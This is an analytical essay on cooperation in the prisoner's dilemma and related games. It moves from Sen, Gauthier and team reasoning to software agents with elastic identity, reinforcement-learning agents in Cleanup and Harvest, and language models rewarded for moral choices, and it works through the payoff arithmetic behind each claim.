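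The two statements are easier to reconcile if we separate describing a choice from explaining it. In 1997, Sen discussed constraints that people place on themselves. Carl, for example, may have a rule against exploiting cooperators. When his partner has cooperated, he rules out the option worth 5 points and takes the best remaining one, worth 3. A mathematician could describe the same choice by keeping every option and lowering the utility of the first from 5 to 2. Carl would then behave as if he were maximising this new utility, but the 2 would not measure how much he wants the points.

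In Basu's example, most passengers on a crowded bus never consider picking a pocket as an option, so they don't weigh the money against the guilt they would feel.

A computer error could help show whether a player cooperates because he is following a rule or because his preferences have changed. Suppose he cooperates, but the computer records a defection, so he gets 5 points and his partner gets none. If he has assurance preferences, he should be sorry, because he values that outcome at 2 and mutual cooperation at 3. If he still wants the 5 points and was only following a rule, he may be pleased, since he got them without doing anything wrong. An experimenter could ask players beforehand how they would feel about such an error. Asking how much they would pay for it would be a poor test, because someone who thinks it wrong to exploit his partner would presumably also think it wrong to buy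 the chance to do so.

Pettit could describe the second player as having a goal about his own conduct, which is not to cheat his partner himself. The disagreement is then partly about whether to call this a goal. Either way, a payoff table needs to record how an outcome came about, as well as each player's points, to distinguish the two players.

### Commitments that people do not notice

Cudd thinks Pettit's objection rests on too narrow an idea of agency. She defines an agent as someone who acts in response to norms, whether or not that involves forming a goal. A person can absorb a norm so thoroughly that he follows it without thinking, which Cudd calls a tacit commitment.

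In Cudd's example, Anil chooses a mango for a dormitory dinner. He may want to impress his girlfriend with authentic Indian cooking, in which case he is pursuing a goal of his own. Or he may choose it because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland. Cudd calls the second case identity-agency, because his behaviour comes from who he is and not from a goal he has adopted.

This may describe much everyday cooperation. Many people return a lost wallet without asking themselves what they want. It is less convincing as a description of someone who looks at a table of payoffs, sees that defecting brings 2 more points, and decides to cooperate. That person knows what he is doing and could give a reason for it, so Pettit can still ask why the reason isn't the cooperator's own.

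### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation to a player who cares only about his own utility. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what gives him the highest utility, so he defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate too, provided that the result is fair enough and better for him than if nobody cooperated. He defects against everyone else. He cooperates even though his utilities are still 5, 3, 1 and 0 and he would get more by exploiting a cooperator.

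This is how someone acting on Sen's assurance ranking would behave. Gauthier adds that people have a selfish reason to become like this, because constrained maximisers get opportunities to cooperate that others miss. Cudd therefore groups his theory with those that explain commitment by the agent's own interest, and points out that this isn't what Sen meant by "commitment".

Whether the disposition benefits those who have it depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions, and Gauthier did not assume that they can do this perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise him and is exploited. In every other case both players defect.

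Everyone can therefore count on at least the 1 point from mutual defection, except when he is exploited. A constrained maximiser gains 2 more points when he meets one of his own kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1 point when a defector exploits him. His average payoff is

1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

A straightforward maximiser gains 4 more points whenever he exploits someone, so his average payoff is

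1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser does better if 2rp is greater than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing both sides by 2rq gives the condition

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/2r

If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2.5, so the chance of mutual recognition must be more than 2.5 times the chance of being exploited by an unrecognised defector.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p must be more than |
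|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 times q |
| 25% | 3.5 times q |
| 50% | 2.5 times q |
| 75% | about 2.2 times q |
| Nearly everyone | 2 times q |

Suppose that half the population is constrained and p is 0.8. If q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 points and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, so straightforward maximisers do better. The required ratio of p to q never falls below 2, because even when almost everyone is constrained, a successful exploiter gains 4 points and a successful cooperator only 2.

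People have some ability to recognise cooperators. In experiments that Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993, people who had talked for half an hour before playing were better than chance at predicting who would defect. But strangers on a website have had no such conversation. If constrained maximisers can't tell cooperators from defectors and cooperate with everyone, p and q are both 1, and the ratio is far too low for Gauthier's argument to give them a reason to cooperate.

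### Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

Even if a player benefits from being a constrained maximiser, it may not be rational to act like one. When Gauthier's player has to choose, he believes that his partner will cooperate, and her choice doesn't depend on what he does now. He would get 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, even though he had to be the sort of person who cooperates to reach this position.

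The philosopher Derek Parfit used a case from Thomas Schelling to show that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A robber threatens a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer affect him and the robber has no reason to make them.

Gauthier replied that we should judge an act by the disposition behind it. If a person has reason to adopt a disposition, he has reason to do what it requires. But this would also justify acts that benefit nobody. It might be useful to be disposed to carry out terrible threats, because other people would usually give in. If someone doesn't give in, though, carrying out the threat harms both sides.

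In the 1990s, Gauthier changed his view to deal with this. He argued that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass this test, because the person who made it would have been better off saying nothing. Cooperating with a cooperator does pass, since the player gets 3 instead of the 1 he would have got if nobody had trusted him. A critic will still object that the player could get 5 by defecting. Gauthier has shown why it is worth becoming a cooperative person, but he needs a further argument for comparing carrying out the plan with never having made it, rather than with breaking it now.

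Binmore objected that Gauthier had changed the game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses without affecting the other's choice. If players can fix their dispositions in advance and others can detect them, each player's choice of disposition affects what his partner does. Nobody disputes that cooperation can be rational in such a game.

### Team reasoning and the Hi-Lo game

Gauthier's player asks which disposition is best for him. In team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed in the 1990s, a player instead asks which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then does his part in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff and treats the players equally, so players who reason this way both cooperate.

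A sceptic may say that team reasoning is just altruism, since a team reasoner seems to want the group to do well. The best reply comes from a simpler game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low without communicating.

| | Second player chooses High | Second player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

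The players have no conflict of interest, and almost everybody thinks it obvious that both should choose High. Yet ordinary game theory doesn't imply that they should. Under its rule that each player should make the best reply to the other, he should choose High if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that she will, and Low if the chance is smaller. To estimate that chance, he has to work out what she expects him to do, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her. Both choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low, because a player who switches to High alone gets nothing.

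Making the players care about each other doesn't help. Suppose that each now wants the largest joint payoff.

| | Second player chooses High | Second player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses High | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Low | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Using the joint payoff doubles every number and changes nothing else. If she chooses Low, the joint payoff is 2 if he also chooses Low and 0 if he chooses High, so both choosing Low is still an equilibrium. A dislike of inequality makes no difference either, because the players always get equal amounts. No utility that depends only on what the two players receive can remove the bad equilibrium, as long as each would rather both got 1 than both got nothing.

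*Homo moralis* can remove it. If his partner chooses Low, his utility is 1 from Low and 2k from High, so he chooses High if k is above 1/2. But besides what people receive, his utility includes what would happen if both players acted alike, which is close to the team's question.

Unlike *homo moralis* and Roemer's players, members of a team can take on different tasks. If two friends are planning a dinner, one can buy the food while the other gets the drinks. But team reasoning doesn't give them a way to decide who does which.

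Hi-Lo also helps with Pettit's objection. We can grant that a team reasoner has made the group's goal his own. But the joint-payoff table shows that adopting this goal doesn't tell him what to do. He also has to reason differently, by choosing among combinations of the group members' actions and not just among his own. Sen can therefore say that committed people depart from individual maximising without denying that they act on goals of their own.

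### What the team wants and who belongs to it

Team reasoners need a way to rank outcomes for the group. Ranking them by total payoff works in the standard game, but it would not if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 7 instead of 5. The total would then be 7 when one player exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate, so a team that ranked outcomes only by their total would plan for one member to exploit the other. Sugden's later work avoids this by requiring that the plan benefit every member.

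Theories of team reasoning also have to allow for people who don't reason as a team. Sugden thought that a player should do his part only if he has some assurance that others will do theirs. Bacharach thought that whether people see a problem as "ours" is a psychological matter and often depends on how the problem is presented. In his theory, the team chooses the plan that is best given that some members may not follow it.

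Suppose that a share t of players reason as a team and everyone else defects. If the team wants the largest total payoff, its members should cooperate however small t is, because each act of cooperation raises the total. If it wants the smaller of the two payoffs to be as large as possible, the answer depends on t. When team reasoners cooperate, the smaller payoff is 3 if both players are team reasoners, 1 if neither is, and 0 otherwise, which averages 3t² + (1 − t)². When they defect, it is always 1, so they should cooperate only if t is above 1/2. A theory of team reasoning therefore predicts little about the prisoner's dilemma until it specifies both the group's aim and the value of t.

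### Testing team reasoning against social preferences

The popularity of High in Hi-Lo is weak evidence for team reasoning. A player who thinks his partner is equally likely to choose either option can expect 1 point from High and half a point from Low, so he will choose High without thinking about the group.

In experiments published in 2008, Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose used games with only one Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for the group. Most people chose the option that follows from team reasoning over the one that leads to the equilibrium. This counts against narrow self-interest, but the psychologist Paul Van Lange replied that people who care about joint payoffs and equality would make the same choices.

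Francesco Guala, Luigi Mittone and Matteo Ploner reported a better test in 2013. They sorted people into groups, had them play a prisoner's dilemma with more than two levels of cooperation, and varied what the players knew about each other's membership. If belonging to a group makes a person care more about its other members, he should be more generous to a fellow member even if she doesn't know that he is one. If he reasons as part of a team, he has to think that she sees them as a team too, so his cooperation should depend on whether both of them know they are in the same group.

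Group membership consistently increased cooperation only when it was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew they belonged to the same group, knew that the other knew, and so on. When only one player knew, the effect was inconsistent. One of the three methods used to create groups failed to give people any sense of belonging.

This is evidence against the idea that people simply put a higher weight on the payoffs of their own group. It is weaker evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's theory, because a player with a strong dislike of inequality also cooperates more when he expects his partner to, and common knowledge of a shared group may raise that expectation. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to compare players who were equally confident that their partner would cooperate but differed in whether they thought of themselves and their partner as a team.

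## Artificial agents rewarded for what others receive

An economist who writes a utility function for a person is guessing what motivates him, and the function explains nothing if she inferred it from the choices it is supposed to explain. A programmer can instead build the function into a software agent. If the agent calculates the utility of each option and picks the highest, and the programmer sets the weight on its partner's points at 0.7, that weight is one of the causes of what the agent does. Binmore called it a fallacy to say that a person defects because defecting has the higher utility, but that explanation is true of an agent built this way.

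Sen's objection to making self-interest true by definition therefore matters less here. The programmer is more concerned with whether the agent will cooperate, with which partners, and how much it will lose to a partner that exploits it.

*Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi et al., 1998) is a panel discussion about what rationality should mean for software agents. Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, argued that the theory of rational choice should be an "empty shell" for choosing the best move given some set of motives. A designer can make an agent benevolent, altruistic or concerned for a group without making it less rational. Castelfranchi added that although everyone claims to know this, economists and the engineers who borrow their mathematics keep assuming that agents are selfish.

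### An elastic sense of self

Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022), in *AI and the Sense of Self*, used Sen's essay as a guide to designing such agents. They retold his story about the stranger who asks the way to the station, and concluded from it that human autonomy rests on a sense of self too rich for a ranking of outcomes to capture. They interpret Sen loosely, since he objected to economists using one ranking for a person's interests, welfare, judgements and choices. Srinivasa and Deshmukh still have the agent maximise a single utility function, but they broaden the self whose interests the function measures.

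In their model, an agent's sense of self has three parts. The identity set contains the agent and whatever else it identifies with. This may include other agents, a group or even a cause such as human rights, as long as the designer can assign it a payoff. The semantic distance, d, measures how remote each member of the set is from the agent, whose distance from itself is 0. The elasticity, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the agent's identity extends. A member's payoff counts γ^d times as much as the agent's own. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the payoff of a member at distance 1 counts for half as much as the agent's own, and that of a member at distance 2 for a quarter.

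The agent's utility is the weighted average of all these payoffs. With one partner, it is

(own payoff + γ^d × partner's payoff) / (1 + γ^d)

Srinivasa and Deshmukh applied the formula to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 6, 1 and 0. The table gives the utilities for a partner at distance 1.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1/3 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It cooperates alone | 0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
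| It defects alone | 10 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average from cooperating | 3 | 4.25 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Average from defecting | 5.5 | 4.25 | 3.8 | 3 |

Cooperation has the higher average payoff once γ exceeds 1/3, and at γ = 1 cooperation and defection have exactly swapped the averages they had at γ = 0. Srinivasa and Deshmukh conclude that an elastic self gives agents a rational reason to cooperate even in a single round.

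The averages, however, apply only if the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. An agent with an elasticity of 1/2 cooperates if it assumes this, but if it knew its partner would cooperate, it would defect, for a utility of 6.7 instead of 6. To cooperate with a known cooperator in this game, it needs an elasticity of at least 2/3. Two agents with elasticities between 1/3 and 2/3 will both cooperate only because each underestimates how likely the other is to cooperate, and if they learn from experience, their cooperation will not last.

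### What the word "self" adds

Dividing by 1 + γ^d scales the utility of every outcome by the same factor, so it never changes which choice has the highest utility or expected utility. Without the division, the agent's utility is its own payoff plus γ^d times its partner's, which is the utility of Becker's altruist with γ^d as the weight. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the agent therefore has the same thresholds as Becker's altruist, 1/4 and 2/3, and plays chicken when γ^d is between them.

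Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022), in *Computational Transcendence*, argue that moral behaviour can follow directly from rational self-interest, without a separate idea such as empathy, altruism or virtue. But the agent's interest includes its partner's payoff only because the programmer put it there. The programmer could delete the word "self" and call γ^d a degree of altruism, and the agent would make the same choices. Describing the agent as self-interested is therefore definitional egoism, which is harmless here as long as nobody takes it as a discovery about morality.

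Distance and elasticity (γ) affect a single choice only through the weight they produce together. An elasticity of 0.25 with a partner at distance 1 gives the same weight as an elasticity of 0.5 with a partner at distance 2. The same is true with several partners, because a designer can double every distance and replace γ by its square root without changing any weight. Having two separate numbers is useful only when something changes one without changing the other, such as a rule that moves an agent further from a partner that has treated it badly.

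The identity set does add something, because it can contain groups. Deshmukh and Srinivasa illustrate this with a three-player game in which each player chooses to be honest or to collude.

| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three are honest | 6 each |
| One colludes alone | 1 for the colluder, 6 for each of the others |
| Two collude | 10 for each colluder, 2 for the third player |
| All three collude | 0 each |

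If the others choose at random, an agent that identifies only with itself averages 5 by being honest and 5.25 by colluding. If it also identifies with "the world", at distance 1, it adds γ times the total of all three payoffs to its own before dividing. Honesty then has the higher average when γ is above 1/9. Deshmukh and Srinivasa conclude from results like this that the more an agent identifies with others, the more reason it has to act responsibly.

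The conclusion again depends on the others choosing at random. Suppose the agent knows that one of them will collude and the other will be honest. Leaving out the division, honesty is worth 6 + 13γ to the agent and colluding is worth 10 + 22γ. It therefore colludes whatever its elasticity is. The more it identifies with the world, the more it gains by colluding, because collusion raises the total from 13 to 22, even though the honest player loses 4 points. Deshmukh and Srinivasa note that two colluders produce a larger total than three honest players (22 against 18), and suggest judging outcomes by the product of the payoffs instead, which favours honesty by 216 to 200. But their agents still add the payoffs, and even an agent that multiplied them would join a lone colluder, since the product would rise from 36 to 200.

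Elastic agents also divide a fixed sum unfairly, so Chhabra and colleagues added a fairness standard for the ultimatum game, the share below which an agent counts a payoff as a loss. They first gave each agent a fixed standard, which it also applied to its partner. With a standard of 70 percent, agents rejected most offers, however closely they identified with each other, because two players can't both have 70 percent. Chhabra and colleagues then made the standard fall as identification rises, to 1 − γ^d, so that agents close to each other accept almost any division. That may suit a family sharing food, the researchers' example, but it also rewards anyone who gets close to an agent and then offers it very little.

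### Selfish agents in a network

Srinivasa and Deshmukh ended their first paper by asking whether a few agents that identify with nobody could invade a population of agents that identify with one another. They then simulated a network of 100 agents that send one another packets of data. A sender gains 10 if its packet arrives and loses 10 if an agent along the way drops it. An agent loses 1 by forwarding another agent's packet and gains nothing, so a selfish agent has no reason to do it.

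An elastic agent shares in the sender's gain or loss. Forwarding turns the sender's loss of 10 into a gain of 10, a difference of 20, so it is worth the cost when γ^d is above 1/20. The agents choose the better option with a probability that rises with the difference in utility. At distance 1 and the basic cost, this rule gives a forwarding probability of 27 percent when γ is 0, 71 percent when it is 0.1 and over 99 percent when it is 0.5. In the simulations, forwarding also rose quickly towards 100 percent as elasticity (γ) increased. The researchers chose payoffs that make the cost of helping very small compared with the sender's gain, so the simulations mostly confirm what the rule already implies.

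After every 200 packets, each agent moved closer to neighbours that had brought it more utility than cost and further from the others. Unlike a fixed weight, this lets the agent respond to how its neighbours behave. It also blurs a distinction that the theory depends on. Deshmukh and Srinivasa contrast identifying with someone, which makes that person's interests one's own, with a "rational association" that lasts only while it is beneficial. The agent's identification has something of both, because it grows and shrinks with what the agent gets from each neighbour.

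In another version, the agents also adjusted their elasticity after comparing what they had received from the network with what they had given. Agents that started with a low elasticity ended at about 0.6 on average, and almost every packet got through. Deshmukh and Srinivasa take this to mean that the designer needn't find the right level, because agents discover it. But their published rule always increases an agent's elasticity, and increases it more when the agent has received more relative to what it gave. The simulation therefore could not have shown agents learning to identify less with others.

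In a further test, 20 percent of the agents were purely selfish and held the best-connected points of the network. The rest kept forwarding nearly as many packets as before. They also moved further from the selfish agents than from one another, but this made little difference to what the selfish agents earned. Judging by the formula, this is because agents that identify more with others are slower to protect themselves. For an agent with an elasticity of 0.5 to be better off dropping a neighbour's packets, its distance must grow from 1 to more than 4.3. With an elasticity of 0.8 the distance must exceed 13, and with an elasticity of 1 no distance is enough, because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

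In actual payoffs, the selfish agents did better than the cooperators, since others forwarded their packets and they forwarded none in return. The cooperators did better only when Deshmukh and Srinivasa added the "virtual" utility that cooperators got from their neighbours' success. They count the network as resilient partly because this virtual utility keeps cooperation worthwhile. By that measure, an agent can lose its entire actual payoff to a selfish neighbour and still have no reason to stop cooperating. Likewise, in their prisoner's dilemma, an agent with an elasticity of 1 that cooperates with a defector gets a utility of 5 and a payoff of 0.

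Whether selfish agents could invade depends on how the surviving agents are selected. If owners keep the programs that earn the most, the selfish program spreads, because virtual utility adds nothing to earnings. Deshmukh and Srinivasa note that everyone's payoff falls as the share of selfish agents grows, and see this as a reason for selfish agents not to multiply. But an owner who switches to a selfish program avoids the whole burden of forwarding and bears only a small part of the harm, so the original dilemma returns. The simulations didn't test this, because the researchers fixed the number of selfish agents in each run.

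Across all the levels of elasticity and shares of selfish agents that Deshmukh and Srinivasa tried, their agents forwarded about 79 percent of packets when only distances could change and about 84 percent when elasticity could change too. They also tested agents that reciprocate, and report that these settled at forwarding about 50 percent. This is a weak comparison, because each reciprocator started with a random probability of forwarding and then copied its neighbours, so the population stayed near its starting average. Reciprocators that began by forwarding everything would have kept doing so among themselves, and could have stopped forwarding packets for the selfish agents.

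### Motives or incentives

Castelfranchi described two ways to make an independent agent serve a group. A designer can leave the agent selfish and change its incentives with rewards, fines or taxes, or build in a motive such as sympathy or loyalty to the group. Castelfranchi noted that human societies use both, and he wanted researchers to find out by experiment which works better in which situations.

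The 5, 3, 1, 0 game shows a weakness in both fines and weights on a partner's payoff. A selfish agent gains 2 points by exploiting a cooperator, so a fine of 4 deters it only if the chance of being caught is at least one half. If inspectors catch only 40 percent of defectors, the expected fine is only 1.6, so the agent defects. An agent with a weight of 0.7 on its partner's payoff cooperates even when nobody is watching, but it also cooperates with partners that always defect.

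Binmore, answering the same question on the panel, said that a workable society can't rely on people being saints. He thought an arrangement would survive only if each person already does best by following it. He was talking about people, but the behavior of selfish agents in the network supports his view when agents belong to different owners who can each change the program. If one company runs the whole network, it can require every agent to have a minimum elasticity, as Deshmukh and Srinivasa propose. Its agents then have no selfish rivals unless outsiders get in, and the company itself collects the gains from cooperation.

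### Goals that have no price

Castelfranchi and his colleague Rosaria Conte also objected to treating utility as a motive. For Castelfranchi, utility is only an abstraction that describes how an agent chooses among its motives. An agent with real motives starts from a particular goal and looks for the means to achieve it, whereas an agent that aims to maximise utility starts from its resources and pursues whatever goal will bring the highest return on them.

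In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) applied this to programs that act on a person's behalf. Such an assistant has to look after goals its user never mentioned. The user's preferences also change as she learns more, and they may not match her interests. Even a complete ranking of her goals may not be enough, Conte argued, because goals are not interchangeable, and people often refuse to give up one for another even when the benefits would outweigh the costs.

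Suppose an assistant is booking a woman's trip to a hospital. She wants a cheap ticket and doesn't want her employer to know about her treatment. If the assistant combines these wishes into a single utility, a large enough saving will make it book through her employer's travel office. Giving privacy more weight only increases the saving required. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in effect requires this kind of trade-off, since it assumes that no outcome is so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

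A weight on a partner's payoff has the same drawback. An agent with a weight of 0.7 cooperates with a cooperator when the payoff from exploiting her is 5, but exploits her when it is more than 5.1. The designer could instead give the agent a rule against exploiting cooperators and let it maximise within the rule, much as Sen described people doing. But every way of booking the ticket carries some small chance that the employer finds out, so an assistant with an absolute privacy rule would never book anything. Conte's objection is a good reason not to put everything into one sum, but a designer who accepts it still has to decide how much risk a rule allows.

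### Agents that learn to share

The agents discussed so far calculate their utilities from a formula. Many artificial agents instead learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a number called a reward after each one, and gradually adjust their behaviour to get more of it. Researchers can change what such an agent learns by changing the reward.

The simplest change to an agent's reward comes from social psychology, where "social value orientation" means the weights a person puts on his own and other people's outcomes. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer rewarded agents with a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs, and found that this made them more likely to learn the better equilibrium of a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier for that game, a selfish player should cooperate only if the chance that his partner will is at least one half, but if he puts a weight of 1/2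 on her payoff, one in six is enough. This lower threshold might explain the result, because it makes agents that start by acting at random much more likely to reach cooperation by chance and stay there. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues trained populations whose members had different orientations.

In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, subtracting from an agent's reward when others got more or less than it did. They used two games that have since become standard tests. In Cleanup, agents on a grid earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and eventually stop growing. An agent can leave the orchard to clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, an apple grows back faster when other apples are close by and never grows back if there are none, so agents that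 pick too many destroy their own supply. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to make another lose 50.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined altruism and fairness in one reward. They compared it with methods from 2016 and 2018. With two agents, the utility is

(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

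where α measures selfishness, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted average that ignores inequality. The table applies it to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with α = 0.3, the value Wei and colleagues chose for both of their games.

| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.6 (used in Harvest) | ρ = 0.2 (used in Cleanup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates alone | 3.5 | 2.76 | 0.84 |
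| It defects alone | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An α of 0.3 gives the other agent's payoff more than twice the weight of the agent's own. With no concern for fairness, such an agent would prefer being exploited to mutual cooperation. Srinivasa and Deshmukh had criticised pure altruism for the same reason. A moderate concern for fairness removes this preference while keeping cooperation dominant. A stronger concern puts the agent in an assurance game, where it needs only about a 5 percent chance that its partner will cooperate to make cooperating worthwhile.

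In Cleanup and Harvest, agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing rewards at each step would make almost any outcome look unequal. Wei and colleagues therefore applied the formula to the total reward each agent went on to collect. They trained pairs of agents for 50,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, ten times for each method, in a hard version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time. The two middle columns run from 0, where one agent gets all the reward or does all the cleaning, to 1, where the agents split the reward or the cleaning equally.

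| What the agents' training rewarded | Joint reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Trials in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| The average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The new reward did best on every measure. In all ten trials with two selfish agents, one cleaned the river and the other didn't. With only two agents, one that refuses to clean may get no apples at all, so cleaning alone is better than nothing. The game was therefore closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, and the results don't show that the new reward would work where a selfish agent never gains by contributing. When cleaning always succeeded, both agents cleaned in only six of ten trials, perhaps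 because one cleaner was then often enough.

In Harvest, altruism and fairness again produced the highest joint reward, 0.72 per step, against 0.58 for agents rewarded for the average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. The agents with the new reward picked apples at a steady rate, while the others used them up. But Wei and colleagues used only one random seed for this comparison, so some of the difference may be due to luck. They also searched for the best values of α and ρ but describe no similar search for the inequity-averse agents' weights.

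Varying the two numbers separately showed more clearly what each does. In Cleanup, agents with a lower α cleaned more, until α became so small that one agent did most of the cleaning for the other's benefit. Lowering ρ hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but divided the work and the apples more equally. In Harvest, fairness achieved little, even in groups of five. Selfish agents there already had almost equal rewards, 0.99 on the same scale, because they ruined the orchard together.

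Every agent in these experiments had a partner with the same reward formula, so the experiments don't show how the cooperators would fare against a selfish newcomer. They might fare badly, because Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders. An agent with an α of 0.3 loses more from a fine on its partner than from an equal fine on itself.

### What a trained agent pursues

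The agents rewarded for the average of both agents' rewards did surprisingly badly. A pair that maximised the average in Cleanup would have earned at least 0.31 per step, since it could have done whatever the altruistic and fair pair did. The trained pair earned 0.18, with one agent cleaning and the other eating. Wei and colleagues mention the known problem that a jointly rewarded agent can receive reward for its partner's work and so may never learn to do any itself.

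Even when training succeeds, the reward doesn't determine what the agent aims at. An elastic agent uses its programmer's formula each time it chooses, whereas a learning agent's formula is used to adjust the agent during training. The result is a network that turns images of the grid into actions. That network may have come to pursue apples for both agents, or it may equally have learned to clean whenever polluted water is in view, which would have earned the same reward in every training episode.

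An experimenter could test whether a trained agent is pursuing apples or cleaning only out of habit by placing it beside a dirty river whose orchard neither agent can reach. An agent pursuing apples should stop cleaning once it can tell that neither agent will get any, while one acting only out of habit would continue. The same kind of test can distinguish concern for a partner's payoff from a warm glow.

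The programmer knows the agent's reward because he wrote it, but this gives him only a limited advantage over the economist. The claim that the trained agent cleans the river because it cares about its partner's apples is still a hypothesis, just as it would be about a person.

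## Language models trained and tested on cooperation games

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, including textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma and stories about sharing and cheating. Its developers then train it further to give helpful answers. Unlike the programmer of an elastic agent, they usually don't specify a weight for other people's payoffs. A model that cooperates may be weighing the other player's payoff, following a rule, or giving the kind of answer people give in its training text.

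*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023) reports an early experiment in which four OpenAI models played the dictator game. The researchers first offered each model a payoff that affected nobody else. The payoffs were tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells the use of its models, and the researchers promised to buy as many as the model accepted. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum in 92 percent of trials, and the other three in fewer than 20 percent. If a model doesn't take more tokens when doing so affects nobody else, giving some away isn't clearly a sacrifice, so only text-davinci-003's gifts were much evidence of altruism. It typically gave about a third of its tokens to another model, and a little under a quarter to a person or a charity. Even so, the researchers claimed only "behavior consistent with" altruism.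 The money for the tokens went to OpenAI, and it is unclear whether a model gains anything when people buy more of them.

### Rewarding a model for keeping a rule

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to give a model moral motives by rewarding it for moral choices. They had Gemma2-2b-it, a small model from Google, play repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the instructions, they gave the model both players' last moves and asked it to choose "action1" or "action2" to get the highest score. They left out the name of the game and any mention of cooperation so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had already learned about the prisoner's dilemma. They trained the model by reinforcement, with a reward for each move.

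They compared four rewards. The first was the model's own points. The second, called utilitarian, was the two players' combined points, which is the utility of Becker's altruist with a weight of 1. The third, called deontological after theories that judge acts by rules, was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. The fourth was the model's own points minus this penalty. The table shows each reward when the other player repeats his last move.

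| | Own points | Utilitarian | Deontological | Own points and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects against a defector | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The deontological reward ignores points, so no gain in points can justify breaking the rule. In the last column, the reward counts points but subtracts 3 for breaking the rule. Exploiting a cooperator gains the model only 1 point, so it does better to keep the rule, but it would do better to break it if the gain were more than 3.

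In the main experiments, the models trained against tit for tat, a program that copies the other player's last move. The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect, even though defecting earns less over many rounds. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, while one who always defects gets 4 once and then 1 a round. The model probably learned to defect because the researchers rewarded each move only for its immediate result. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the two models with the penalty learned not to exploit cooperators. When the researchers switched from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training, the model partly gave up defecting.

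They then tested the models in four other games against an opponent that moved at random, and renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". The deontological model almost never broke its rule. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where defecting would have produced a larger total. It seems to have learned simply to cooperate rather than to maximize the total, perhaps because cooperating always raised the total in training.

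It may have learned even less than that, perhaps only to choose the lower-numbered action. Action1 meant cooperation in the main training and action3 did in the tests, so that habit would produce the same results. When the researchers swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the model's behaviour changed. They concluded that it had given the two labels fixed meanings and could not reason about them in reverse. A habit of choosing the lower number can't explain the deontological model, which mostly defected after the other player had defected. But that model could have followed its rule by responding to the other player's last move and ignoring the payoffs.

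### Teaching a utility function by example

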